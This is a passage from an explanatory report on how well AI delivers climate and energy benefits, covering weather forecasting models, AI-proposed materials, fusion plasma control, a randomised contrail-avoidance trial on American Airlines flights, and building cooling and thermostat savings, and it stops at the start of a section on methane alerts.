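The error is smallest when the forecast's variability relative to the real weather (σ) equals its correlation with the real weather (ρ). With a correlation of 0.6, a forecast with realistic variability (σ = 1) has an error of 0.8, while one with 40% less variability has an error of 0.64. Small weather features are the hardest to predict, so training smooths them the most. GraphCast's grid points are about 28 kilometres apart, but Subich and colleagues put its effective resolution at 1,250 kilometres. Three and a half days before storm Eunice reached Britain in February 2022, GraphCast forecast a storm that was too weak.

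They then changed the training objective so that GraphCast could no longer lower its error by smoothing its forecasts, and retrained it for the equivalent of 26 days on one graphics processor. Its effective resolution improved to 160 kilometres, and its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds also got better. Much of the smoothing had therefore come from the training objective, and removing it took little computing.

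### Forecasts as probabilities

A more common remedy is to train the model to produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that together show how likely each outcome is. One way to score an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = average distance from members to outcome − ½ × average distance between members

In the wind farm example, an ensemble with half its members at 10 and half at 30 scores 10 − 5, or 5, at each farm. The single blurred forecast of 20 scores 10. Guessing one farm or the other also scores 10 on average. Blurring no longer gives the best score, and an operator can see from the ensemble that either farm may shut down.

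The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trained its AI ensemble on a version of this score. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) reports that the AI ensemble beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks). Google DeepMind's GenCast instead generates each ensemble member from random noise. Its successor, WeatherNext 2, was trained on CRPS and improved on GenCast's score by an average of 6.5%, according to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025).

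### Record-breaking weather

Record heat and cold matter to grid operators because they push up demand, often when power stations and lines are under strain. They are also a hard test for AI because, by definition, the training data contain nothing as extreme for that place and time of year.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics model. They defined a record as any value in 2018 or 2020 that was hotter, colder or windier than anything at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately. GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature overall, but on the records HRES had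 smaller errors than all three AI models at nearly every lead time. The further temperatures rose above the old heat record, the more the AI models underestimated them, as if their forecasts were capped near the hottest value in their training data.

Scoring forecasts only on days when a record occurred rewards a forecaster who predicts a record every day, a flaw known as the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared HRES with GraphCast on events that both had forecast as records, and HRES still performed better.

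Two months later, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three AI models against HRES for the same year, 2020. It found that GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds. It first converted each model's single forecast into probabilities, based on what usually happened when the model forecast that value. If days usually reach 39 °C when GraphCast forecasts 36 °C, the conversion turns a 36 °C forecast into a high probability of temperatures near 39 °C.

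The two results are compatible: GraphCast's raw forecast understates a record, but a user who corrects it may learn more from it than from HRES. However, Biegert and colleagues fitted their correction to the same year they tested it on, which a real forecaster cannot do. They also used a grid of 1.5 degrees, about 165 kilometres at the equator, which averages away many local peaks.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, avoided the conversion by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They tested an operational version of GenCast and WeatherNext 2 on forecasts of 2022 land temperatures up to five days ahead. They also included a tougher baseline, the physics ensemble with a simple statistical correction fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

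| Ensemble | Improvement in record-heat probabilities, 3 days ahead | Heat records above every member |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics | Baseline | 39–45% |
| ECMWF physics, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast, operational | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than any member of the physics ensemble had forecast, even 12 hours ahead. Correcting the physics output removed most such misses, so a supplier who compares an AI forecast only with the raw output has chosen an easy baseline. But the corrected ensemble also forecast about 39% more records than occurred, while both AI ensembles were within about 6% of the actual number.

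The ranking depends partly on which data the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimate of current weather, which contained 795,818 heat records in 2022. ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that most developers train on, contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. When scored against ERA5, the physics ensemble did better than AI on records at some lead times. When scored against readings from 5,778 weather stations, AI did better again, by 7% to 19%. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than any AI ensemble member predicted, so the smaller miss rates in the table are too optimistic for a utility concerned with one city.

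This is the best evidence so far that AI ensembles can match or beat physics ensembles on record heat, and it weakens April's verdict a good deal. But it covers only one variable in one year, and does not test record wind, which matters more to wind farms. ECMWF has also since given its physics ensemble a finer grid.

AI weather models are likely to fail on weather that has no precedent anywhere in their training data. In April 2024 a storm brought an average of 60 millimetres of rain to the area around Dubai in 12 hours. The most in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model both forecast more than 50 millimetres, while FuXi forecast less than 33. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, attribute the two models' success to similar and equally violent storms elsewhere in the training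 data. They found no sign that the models could extrapolate from weaker storms. In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers removed every strong cyclone (category 3 to 5) from a model's training data, and it could no longer forecast category 5 storms. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, the model could still forecast category 5 storms.

AI is now good at forecasting hurricane tracks. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports a preliminary analysis of forecasts for Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026. Traditional ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day too late, while Google DeepMind's model predicted the landfall time to within a few hours, three days ahead. Isaias is a single storm, but the model has also beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts so far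 this season.

### AI forecasts in daily use

Weather services have kept their physics models and added AI ones. ECMWF began issuing a single AI forecast in February 2025 and an ensemble that July (ECMWF 2025). The current version of the ensemble, from May 2026, produces 51 forecasts of 15 days each, four times a day, according to ECMWF's *aifs ens 2.0*.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its own AI weather models in December 2025. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that the AI ensemble gave skilful forecasts 18 to 24 hours further ahead than NOAA's traditional ensemble. In early tests, a hybrid of the two ensembles consistently outperformed both, so even a weather service convinced that AI is better has a practical reason to keep funding physics models.

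Another reason is that most AI models still start from an estimate of current weather that a physics-based system helps to produce. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when ECMWF tested an upgrade to that system, errors in the existing AI model's temperature forecasts rose by up to 20%, although the AI model itself had not changed. Retraining on data from the upgraded system removed nearly all of the increase. The AI forecasts a utility buys can therefore get worse when an organisation it has no contract with changes its system.

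Scores can also miss improvements. ECMWF's new model represents how air rises and sinks in the tropics much more realistically, but Clare and colleagues say this did not lead directly to better scores.

### When a better forecast saves fuel

None of these comparisons measured how much fuel a power system burned. A forecast saves fuel only if the control room uses it to start fewer plants, or to keep fewer gas plants in reserve below full output, where they use more fuel per unit of electricity.

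Suppose a forecast of wind output has errors with a standard deviation of 500 megawatts, and the operator wants to cover 99% of possible shortfalls. If the errors follow a bell curve, the operator needs 2.33 × 500, or 1,165 megawatts of reserve. If a better forecast cuts the standard deviation to 400 megawatts, the requirement falls to 932 megawatts. But if the rules require 1,200 megawatts regardless of the forecast, the reserve stays the same. It should also stay the same if the new forecast shrinks everyday errors but leaves the worst 1% as bad as before, since the reserve exists for those.

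Whether to start a standby plant depends on whether the chance of a shortage is above a threshold. If starting the plant costs £20,000 and a shortage without it would cost £100,000, starting it is worthwhile when the chance is above 20%. A better forecast that lowers the estimated chance from 60% to 40% doesn't change the decision, but one that lowers it from 25% to 15% means the plant can stay off.

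The probabilities also have to match how often events actually happen. In 2022, heat records occurred about 1.5 times as often as the uncorrected physics ensemble had forecast three days ahead, according to figures from Wessel and colleagues. If an operator's shortage forecasts had the same fault, a stated 15% chance of a shortage would really be about 22%, which is high enough that the plant should run. A better forecast would then lead the operator to burn more fuel, which may prevent a blackout. The supplier shouldn't list that benefit under avoided emissions.

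Relative economic value is a score that more closely reflects users' decisions. It measures the share of a perfect forecast's benefit that a user would get, given the cost of acting and the loss from failing to act. WeatherNext 2 matches or beats GenCast on this score for extreme heat and wind. The calculation assumes that users always act on the forecast, but control rooms do not.

### From predicted crystal to product

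Materials researchers start from a different proxy, thermodynamic stability. A crystal is stable if no mixture of other compounds of the same elements has lower energy. Otherwise, it would tend to turn into that mixture. Google DeepMind's GNoME (2023) used neural networks to estimate the energies of candidate crystals, checked promising ones with quantum-mechanical calculations, and retrained the networks on the results. It proposed 2.2 million new structures, about 380,000 of them stable.

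A list that long is useful only if researchers can find the few good candidates in it. Suppose 1% of 100,000 candidates would work in a battery, and a screening model accepts 90% of those but also 5% of the rest. The model classifies about 95% of all candidates correctly, but its shortlist contains 900 useful materials and 4,950 useless ones. A laboratory that can make 100 materials a year would find about 15 that work by picking from the shortlist, compared with about one by picking at random from all the candidates. The screen is therefore valuable even though about 85% of its shortlist is wrong. But giving the laboratory ten times as many candidates of the same quality would still yield about 15 successes a year, because it can make only 100 of them.

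Critics doubt that GNoME's candidates are worth testing in experiments. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that the candidates combined novelty, credibility and usefulness, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). One concern is that the calculations assume every atom has a fixed place. In many real materials, different metals share the same sites, and this disorder can decide whether a compound forms at all (*AI4X Roadmap*, 2025). GNoME's proposals are rich in metals. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) applied a model that predicts which structures chemists can make, and found that 81% of the four-element structures the model accepted had at least three metals, compared with 23% of the four-element compounds chemists have actually made.

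In a public sample of 5,000 GNoME structures, only 3.6% used a combination of elements found in any known crystal recorded since 1980, according to *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026). The sample was hand-picked, so the full set may differ. A discovery tool is meant to find new materials, but the model has few experiments to learn from when materials are this unfamiliar.

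In GNoME's defense, its team presented the list as a starting point and acknowledged that making each crystal can take months of laboratory work. The synthesis model in *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* also accepted 347,833 of 554,054 structures, or 63%. The same paper matched only seventeen GNoME structures to recent syntheses, but that doesn't give a success rate, because nobody has counted how many of the others chemists tried to make.

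### The A-Lab dispute

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried in 2023 to speed up the next step. Its software chose recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an X-ray instrument checked the products. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) cites the original result of 41 out of 58 target materials made in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

The dispute was about how A-Lab checked what it had made. X-rays scatter from a powder in a pattern of peaks, and software adjusts a model of the expected crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. A new, ordered compound and a disordered version of a known one can give almost the same pattern, so a good fit is only a proxy for having made the target. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data, questioned the automated fitting, said that it neglected disorder, and concluded that A-Lab had discovered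 no new materials.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* reports that A-Lab's team published a correction in 2026, which upholds 36 of 40 reported successes and calls the other four inconclusive. The amended account includes 57 targets, so the success rate falls to 63%. The correction answers part of the criticism, because the robots mostly made what the team said they made. But the team now claims only that the materials were new to the prediction platform, largely conceding the critics' objection about whether they were new to science.

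Even when no one disputes that a new material has been made, its performance, cost and ease of manufacture still have to be established. For example, a solid that captures carbon dioxide might cost $50 a kilogram, and each kilogram might absorb 50 grams of the gas per use. If the solid survives 10,000 uses, each kilogram captures half a tonne, so the material costs $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide. If moisture in the exhaust gas ruins it after 1,000 uses, the cost is $1,000 per tonne. Researchers can't tell how many uses it will survive in moist exhaust from its predicted stability or from a week-long test in dry gas. A factory also has to make tonnes of the solid at the same quality as the first few grams, from elements it can buy in quantity.

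### Materials that laboratories have made and tested

The most persuasive results come from projects that measured performance in a working device. In 2025 Ju Li's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in *Nature* CRESt, a system that combines language models with laboratory robots. The group used it to explore more than 900 chemical compositions and run 3,500 electrochemical tests in three months. The best catalyst delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium, and the team tested it in a fuel cell. Power per dollar is much closer to what a manufacturer wants than calculated stability is, but it leaves out how long the catalyst lasts. The fuel cell also ran on formate, and cells of that type have a small market.

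Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, announced in January 2024 that they had narrowed 32 million candidate battery materials to 18. The laboratory made a solid electrolyte, the part of a battery that carries ions between the electrodes. Sodium replaces up to 70% of the lithium in this material, which the laboratory used in a small test battery. The material has therefore been synthesized and has had a first performance check, but a commercial cell would also need to charge fast enough and last many hundreds of cycles.

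*AI streamlines search for new ceramics that generate electricity* (Dehnel and Lucas, 2026) describes how researchers at Pennsylvania State University asked a language model to suggest compositions for ceramics that generate electricity when squeezed. The researchers chose among the suggestions and built one of the ceramics into a device that harvests energy from vibrations. The device works, but because experts picked the candidates, measuring how much the model helped would require a comparison with experts working without it. Such devices can replace batteries in small sensors, so their effect on emissions would be small in any case.

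Robots can also improve known materials. Rainbow, a laboratory with four robotic modules, made 3,648 batches of light-emitting perovskite nanocrystals, adjusting the recipe to improve brightness and colour purity. It then increased the batch size 30-fold, a step missing from many discovery papers.

Catalyst research has a more basic data problem. If laboratories measure the same catalyst differently, a model trained on their combined results may learn the differences in how they measure. AZoCleantech's *Better AI Catalyst Data Speeds Up Carbon to Fuel Shift* (2026) reports that four laboratories led by SLAC, an American national laboratory, worked together to make their training data for fuel catalysts reproducible. Later predictions depend on this kind of work. In October, Caltech's *DOE Funds AI-Driven Catalyst Discovery Project as Part of Genesis Mission* (2026) announced a catalyst project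 that has only just received its funding, so it counts as a plan rather than a result.

### Plasma control for fusion

In some research, the measured quantity is very close to the immediate goal. One example is controlling a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in magnetic fields so that atomic nuclei can fuse. Instabilities can grow within milliseconds, so a controller has to adjust the magnets quickly and precisely to keep the plasma in a chosen shape and position. Engineers can score the controller by how far the plasma strays from that target.

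In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center showed in *Nature* that a controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator could control plasma magnetically in a real tokamak in Lausanne. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the approach to DIII-D, a larger machine in San Diego. Its controller computes commands directly from magnetic measurements, without first calculating the plasma's shape as conventional controllers do. A demonstration on DIII-D followed in 2026. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites related work on several Chinese tokamaks, some of it in simulation.

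Running a controller on the real machine is a demanding test because a controller that exploits errors in its simulator will fail within a fraction of a second. A solar forecast, by contrast, can be slightly wrong for months before anyone notices.

A fusion reactor that can hold a plasma steady is still far from producing electricity for sale. In 2023 the JET tokamak in England released 69 megajoules of fusion energy in about five seconds, a record at the time. That is 19 kilowatt-hours of heat, less than JET's heating systems had put in.

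A fusion power plant needs fusion to release many times the power that heats the plasma. Suppose the heating systems deliver 50 megawatts to the plasma and fusion releases ten times as much, the ratio the international ITER project is aiming for. The plant collects 550 megawatts of heat and turns 40% of it into 220 megawatts of electricity. If the heating systems are 40% efficient, they draw 125 megawatts, and magnets, cooling and pumps might take another 50, which leaves 45 to sell. If fusion releases only five times the heating power, the plant makes 120 megawatts, needs 175, and has to buy the difference from the grid, even though the controller could score equally well in both cases.

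Better control helps a plant reach a high ratio and avoid sudden shutdowns, but the plant still needs walls that survive years of neutron bombardment, a way to breed tritium fuel, and a price that competes with wind and gas.

### Questions for each stage

The evidence in the right-hand column should come from someone other than the supplier where possible.

| Stage | Question | Evidence that would answer it |
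|---|---|---|
| Forecast: average skill | Does the model score well because it smooths? | Variability of forecasts and real weather compared at the scale of the user's sites |
| Forecast: extremes | Do events with a stated 20% chance happen about 20% of the time? | Several years of results at the user's own weather stations, with a corrected physics ensemble as the baseline |
| Forecast: reliability | What happens when the input data change? | Scores before and after the last upgrade of the system that supplies the data |
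| Forecast: use | Which decisions would have been different? | A replay of last year's reserve and start-up decisions with the old and new forecasts |
| Material: prediction | Could a known or disordered compound explain the result? | A search of crystal databases, and calculations that allow for disorder |
| Material: synthesis | Did the laboratory make the target? | Raw X-ray data, a second method of analysis, a repeat by another laboratory and a list of failed attempts |
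| Material: performance | Does it work in a device, and for how long? | Tests in a full-size cell or in real exhaust gas, next to the best existing material |
| Material: cost and manufacture | Can a factory make it at a price people will pay? | Quotes for the ingredients, the share of batches that pass inspection, and samples from a pilot line |
| Fusion | Does the whole plant produce more electricity than it uses? | Metered power in and out over months, including shutdowns |

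## Testing whether the savings happen

A forecast or a controller that scores well in research may still save nothing once people start using it. The way to find out is a field test, which compares what happens with the system and without it in ordinary working conditions. A sound test follows these steps:

1. Choose the outcome before the test starts, and make it as close as possible to the result people want.
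2. Fix the baseline that the system has to beat.
3. Use chance to decide which flights, buildings or days get the system, so that the groups differ only by luck.
4. Blind the measurement, so that whoever scores the outcome cannot favour one group.
5. Report the result for everyone offered the system, including those who ignored it.
6. Keep measuring for long enough to see whether the effect lasts.

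The fifth step gives the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average over everyone offered the system. The per-protocol effect is the average over only those who used it as intended. If a tool halves emissions for users who follow its advice, but only one in ten does, the per-protocol effect is 50% and the intent-to-treat effect is about 5%. Someone deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know the intent-to-treat effect, while the per-protocol effect is what an engineer needs to improve it.

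### A trial of contrail avoidance

Aviation provides the best worked example in this field. Contrails are ice clouds that form behind aircraft in cold, humid air. Most vanish quickly, but some spread and trap heat. *The UK and Google are testing changes to flight paths* (McDermott, 2026) cites an estimate from the non-profit Contrails.org that contrails cause 1% to 2% of global warming. An aircraft can often avoid making a contrail by flying a little higher or lower, if someone can predict where the humid air will be.

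*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a 17-week trial on American Airlines flights from the United States to Europe, from January to May 2025. Google supplied the contrail forecasts, using a model that takes ECMWF weather forecasts and predicts the probability that an aircraft at a given place and height will leave a contrail visible to GOES-East, an American weather satellite. The team multiplied that probability by the average warming from contrails at the same latitude, season and local time, calculated from a simulated year of flights. They called this average "climatological" because it reflects typical conditions rather than the weather on the day.

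The outcome measure was the length of contrail visible in satellite images. Warming would have been closer to the real goal, but nobody has properly validated the models that estimate the warming from a single contrail. Targeting length alone would have been risky because contrails also reflect sunlight, and some daytime ones cool the planet. Weighting the forecast by average warming steered the system towards evening and night-time contrails, which almost always warm the planet. Choosing eastbound flights, which mostly cross the Atlantic at night, had the same effect.

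American's planning software, made by Flightkeys, already looks for the route with the lowest total cost of fuel, delays and overflight charges. The team added a charge of $50 for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent in the contrail forecast, so a forecast of 10 tonnes added $500 to the cost of a flight. If jet fuel costs $800 a tonne, the software would choose a route that burns up to about 0.6 tonnes more fuel to avoid the whole charge. Burning that much fuel would emit about 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The price works like the comfort weight in the office heating example. With a higher price, flights would have avoided more contrails but burned more fuel.

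The trial included only flights whose ordinary route was forecast to cause at least 10 tonnes of contrail warming. The researchers chose this threshold by looking at 95 pre-trial flights, because the software rarely found a route that helped much for flights below it. The results therefore apply to flights that meet the threshold, not to American's whole schedule.

For flights in the treatment group, the software offered dispatchers a contrail-avoiding plan alongside the usual ones and marked the flight with a coloured border. Dispatchers, who plan each flight and share responsibility for it with the pilots, were free to ignore the new plan. For flights in the control group, dispatchers saw nothing unusual.

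### Assigning routes instead of flights

Every two or three weeks, the team randomly assigned each pair of cities to the treatment or control group, with a 50% chance of each. Randomising by route was easier for the airline than randomising by flight, but it left the groups less alike. For instance, New York JFK to London Heathrow was in the control group in all five rounds from week 5 onwards, while Philadelphia to Zurich was in the treatment group in all five. Boeing 777s made up 74% of control flights and 50% of treatment flights. The rest were Boeing 787s, which burn less fuel.

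An imbalance like this can produce an apparent saving even if no routes change. Suppose a 777 burns 10 units of fuel per kilometre and a 787 burns 7. The control group would average 9.22 units and the treatment group 8.5, an apparent saving of 8%. In the real data, treatment flights used 7.2% less fuel per kilometre than control flights. When Sankar and colleagues compared flights only within the same aircraft type, the difference shrank to 0.55%.

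The remaining 0.55% is probably not real either, since avoiding contrails should take slightly more fuel. Sankar and colleagues attribute it to other differences between the groups, such as routes and weather. Their abstract reports no statistically significant difference in fuel use, although this one is just significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.044). For the 112 flights that flew the new plan, the difference was 0.02%, with an uncertainty range from 1.17% less fuel to 1.16% more. In earlier simulations, avoiding contrails increased an airline's total fuel use by 0.1% to 0.2%. Narrowing the uncertainty to a tenth of a percentage point would take about 60,000 flights, so the trial does not show that avoiding contrails takes no extra fuel.

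### Counting contrails from space

The team analysed the satellite images only after the trial ended, so nobody could adjust the trial in response to early results. Software then found contrails in the images, calculated where the wind would have carried each aircraft's exhaust, and matched the two. In the control group, 5.9% of the distance flown had a visible contrail. The count covered only the Atlantic west of 30° west, where the satellite has a good view, and the forecast was set to zero east of that line.

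In a test on synthetic contrails, about one in five matches linked a contrail to the wrong flight. These errors affect both groups and tend to hide a real reduction, because a flight that left no contrail can be matched to a neighbouring flight's contrail.

The same software also labelled the images used to train the forecast, so the forecast learned to predict the contrails that this software can detect. The software cannot show whether rerouted aircraft left others that it misses. Sankar and colleagues cite simulations in which visible contrails account for 57% of total contrail length but 97% of the heat that contrails trap in clear skies. The missed contrails may therefore matter little, but checking a sample of flights with ground cameras or a sharper satellite would be better than relying on a simulation.

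### Why 11.6% and 62% do not fit together

Contrail length per kilometre flown was 11.6% lower across the 1,232 treatment flights than across the 1,172 control flights (the intent-to-treat effect). It was 62% lower on the 112 flights that followed the new plan (the per-protocol effect).

Those 112 flights were 9.1% of the treatment group, and 62% of 9.1% is only 5.6%. If the rest of the group flew as usual, about half of the 11.6% has no obvious cause. According to the paper, dispatchers released 15.4% of eligible flights on the new plan, which matches 190 out of 1,232, but 7.8% flew it, which would be 96 flights rather than 112. The paper also reports that around half of the released plans were not flown as planned, which fits 96 better. The 7.8% may be left over from an earlier count, but using it lowers the 5.6% to 4.8% and widens the gap slightly.

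The paper's totals for contrail distance show where the rest came from. The control group averaged 255 kilometres of contrail per flight.

| Treatment flights | Number | Contrail per flight | Compared with control | Contribution to the total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flew the new plan | 112 | 95 km | −63% | 5.7 points |
| Released on the new plan but did not follow it | 78 | 277 km | +8% | −0.5 points |
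| Released on an ordinary plan | 1,042 | 239 km | −6% | 5.4 points |
| All | 1,232 | 228 km | −11% | 10.6 points |

(The total is 10.6% instead of 11.6% because the table counts contrail per flight and not per kilometre flown.)

Half of the reduction came from flights whose dispatchers had kept an ordinary plan. Selection may explain this. If dispatchers used the new plan mainly on flights that would have formed unusually long contrails, the remaining flights would have had shorter ones anyway. For selection to be the full explanation, the 190 flights released with the new plan would have had to be on course to form about 345 kilometres of contrail each.

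The paper's evidence suggests the opposite. For each released flight, Sankar and colleagues used the forecast to estimate how much contrail the ordinary plan, which the software also produced, would have made. Compared with that estimate, the reduction was 25% for all released flights and 49% for those that flew the new plan. This implies that the released flights would have made roughly 226 kilometres of contrail each on their ordinary plans, less than the control average. Dispatchers told the researchers they used the new plans less when busy, and bad weather keeps them busy and may also coincide with more contrails.

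By this calculation, the new plans removed only about 3% of the treatment group's contrails. The 62% figure also seems somewhat too high. A flight counted as having flown the plan only if the forecast warming along its actual path stayed close to what the plan predicted, which excluded aircraft that strayed into humid air. The 78 excluded flights had more contrail than the control flights.

Chance could account for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for the 11.6% runs from 2.1% to 20.3%, so effects of 3% and 5.6% are both compatible with the data. The interval should probably be wider, because the researchers treated flights as independent when they had randomised routes, and flights on one route in the same fortnight share much of their weather. They made only about 180 assignments of a route to a group. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the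 number of flights per assignment and r is how strongly their results are correlated. With 13 flights per assignment and a modest correlation of 0.05, the interval would be roughly 0% to 23%.

Even so, the drop on flights that flew the plan is too large to be luck, and it remains when those flights are compared with their own ordinary plans. But an airline that expects the same uptake should assume a cut of 3% to 6% on eligible flights and treat 11.6% as the optimistic case.

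Raising uptake would help far more than improving the forecast. If 60% of eligible flights flew the plan and each cut its contrails by 49%, the total would fall by about 29%. Many of the obstacles were ordinary software problems. The map showed humid regions only from above, so dispatchers could not see why a plan changed altitude. A feature that helps flights join the standard Atlantic tracks did not work with the new plans. Some dispatchers and crews also disliked altitude changes in mid-ocean. Buntz (2026), in *Google’s AI cut contrails 62% on American Airlines flights*, calls the low uptake rate arguably the most important number in the study.

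### From contrails to warming

Sankar and colleagues also estimated that warming from contrails fell by 13.7% across the treatment group and by 69% on flights that followed the plan. They calculated these figures by multiplying the contrails detected in satellite images by the average warming for that time and place. In the public review of *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026), one referee asked the team to remove such results, calling them "more or less random" because the weather on a given day largely determines how much warming a contrail causes.

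The team replied in July 2026 that most of the variation between flights lies in whether a lasting contrail forms at all, which they had observed. They also added a second estimate, based on the actual weather, that put the reduction at 83% for flights that flew the plan. It is reassuring that both methods found a large cut, but the gap between 69% and 83% for the same 112 flights shows how rough such estimates are. The second referee correctly objected that contrail length is only an intermediate proxy for climate impact. The contrail count is therefore better treated as the trial's finding, and the warming figures as an interpretation of it.

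There is a larger scientific dispute about how much contrails warm the climate. Buntz cites 2025 research that found more than 80% of long-lived contrails form inside existing thin cloud, where they may warm less and occasionally cool. If that holds up, avoiding a kilometre of contrail is worth less than the trial's $50 charge implied, and the case for burning extra fuel to avoid it is weaker.

### Repeating the result

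One trial at one airline cannot show that the effect lasts. American's trial ran from winter to late spring with volunteers, some of whom used the new plans far more than others. By March 2026 the airline had not made contrail avoidance a routine part of its planning, according to Buntz. *Feasibility test of per-flight contrail avoidance in commercial aviation* (Sanekommu, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier, smaller randomised trial, checked by hand, that found 63.6% fewer contrails. That supports the idea that avoidance physically works, but participating pilots made the adjustments themselves, so the trial reveals little about what happens when busy staff can decline.

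In September 2026 Google announced results from a trial with Cathay Pacific. In *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific*, Armada and Vogler (2026) report that more than 80 flights followed contrail-avoiding routes, cutting contrail warming by an estimated 40%. They describe no control group, and one route, Hong Kong to Singapore, accounted for more than half of the reduction. The 40% figure is more comparable to American's 62% than to its 11.6%, because it covers only flights that followed the advice.

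In the next large test, Operation Blue Skies, air traffic controllers will decide which flights to move, instead of leaving the choice to dispatchers. The British government launched the test in August 2026, and controllers will tell some flights over the north-east Atlantic to change altitude by up to 2,000 feet. Contrails.org's *Operation Blue Skies* lists 20 to 40 test days in each of two winters, 2026–27 and 2027–28. About 10,000 flights should pass through on those days, and controllers expect to move 1% to 5% of them, McDermott reports. The researchers will look for a change in contrails across the whole airspace, so the result will include flights that cannot move.

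Measuring contrails across the whole airspace avoids having to work out who followed the plan, but the result then depends heavily on which days researchers compare. If controllers act on days with severe contrail forecasts and researchers compare them with ordinary days, even a successful trial could appear to make contrails worse. Choosing days with similar forecasts and tossing a coin to decide which ones controllers act on would solve this.

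### Cooling plants and buildings

The best-known field result for AI control is from Google, which reported in 2016 that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling at one of its data centres by 40%. Cooling is a small part of an efficient data centre's electricity use, and Google equated the saving to 15% of the site's overhead, the electricity that does not reach the computers. At a power usage effectiveness of 1.12, roughly Google's average at the time, that saving is about 1.6% of the site's electricity.

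Two years later Google let the software control cooling directly and reported savings of around 30%, up from 12% when direct control began. The increase suggests that the controller kept learning. But Google measured savings against performance before AI control, so the figure would also include anything else the engineers improved in the meantime.

Savings in other people's buildings are lower. Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a later version of the system at two commercial sites and found savings of about 9% and 13%. They list evaluation among the hardest parts of the work. There is no identical building to use as a control, and a building's energy use depends on the weather and on how many people are inside.

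In 2025, Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on field demonstrations of advanced heating and cooling control, using either reinforcement learning or an older method that plans ahead with a model of the building. They judged that 71% of the demonstrations used potentially misleading methods to estimate savings. The others cut costs by an average of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, with longer tests given more weight. Only 13 of the papers reported or discussed the costs of installing and maintaining the system. A 13% saving is well worth having in a large office, but it might never cover the cost of the engineers' time in a small one.

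The most common mistake is comparing one year's energy use with the next. Suppose a cooling plant used 100 megawatt-hours last July and 88 this July, after the owner installed an AI controller. That looks like a 12% saving. But if this July was 2 °C cooler and each degree cuts demand by 5%, the old controller would have used about 90, so the AI saved only about 2%. A different error occurs when the old controller was badly tuned. The AI may use 20% less energy than the old controller did, when a technician could have saved 15% by retuning it in an afternoon.

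A better test switches between the two controllers. Once the operator is satisfied that the AI can run the equipment safely, a random draw decides which controller runs each day. After a few months, both will have run on roughly the same mix of hot days, cool days and public holidays. Because buildings store heat, one controller can affect the other's results. If the AI cools the walls overnight and the old controller takes over at dawn, the old controller starts with a cold building and appears more efficient than it is. Running each controller for several days at a time and discarding the first day of each block removes most of this error. The test should also record indoor temperatures.

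### Smart thermostats

Homes are easier to study because there are enough of them for randomised trials. In 2015 Nest, Google's thermostat company, compared customers' bills before and after installation and reported savings of about 10% to 12% on heating and 15% on cooling. These customers had chosen to buy a smart thermostat and track their energy use online, so many were probably trying to save energy in other ways too.

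*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that put smart thermostats in a random subset of Californian homes. More than 16 million readings of electricity and gas use over 18 months gave little evidence that the thermostats affected energy use. The devices' records of how people used them suggest that residents' own settings cancelled the savings that engineers had predicted.

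Suppose a thermostat saves 8% by turning the heating down at night and while everyone is out. A household that used to leave the heating at 20 °C all day gets the full saving. A household that always turned it off by hand before leaving saves nothing, and may use more if the thermostat warms the house before they return. Suppose also that the second kind of household is twice as common as the first. If half of the second group use 8% more and the rest use the same, the average saving is zero, even though the device works as designed in a third of homes.

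Thermostats can still work well for shifting when electricity is used. In a randomised trial in Ontario, Blonz and colleagues found that thermostats which responded automatically to time-of-day prices moved air conditioning out of the expensive hours. Residents only had to leave the settings alone. A utility therefore has better evidence for buying thermostats to reduce its evening peak than to reduce its customers' total consumption.

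### Methane alerts

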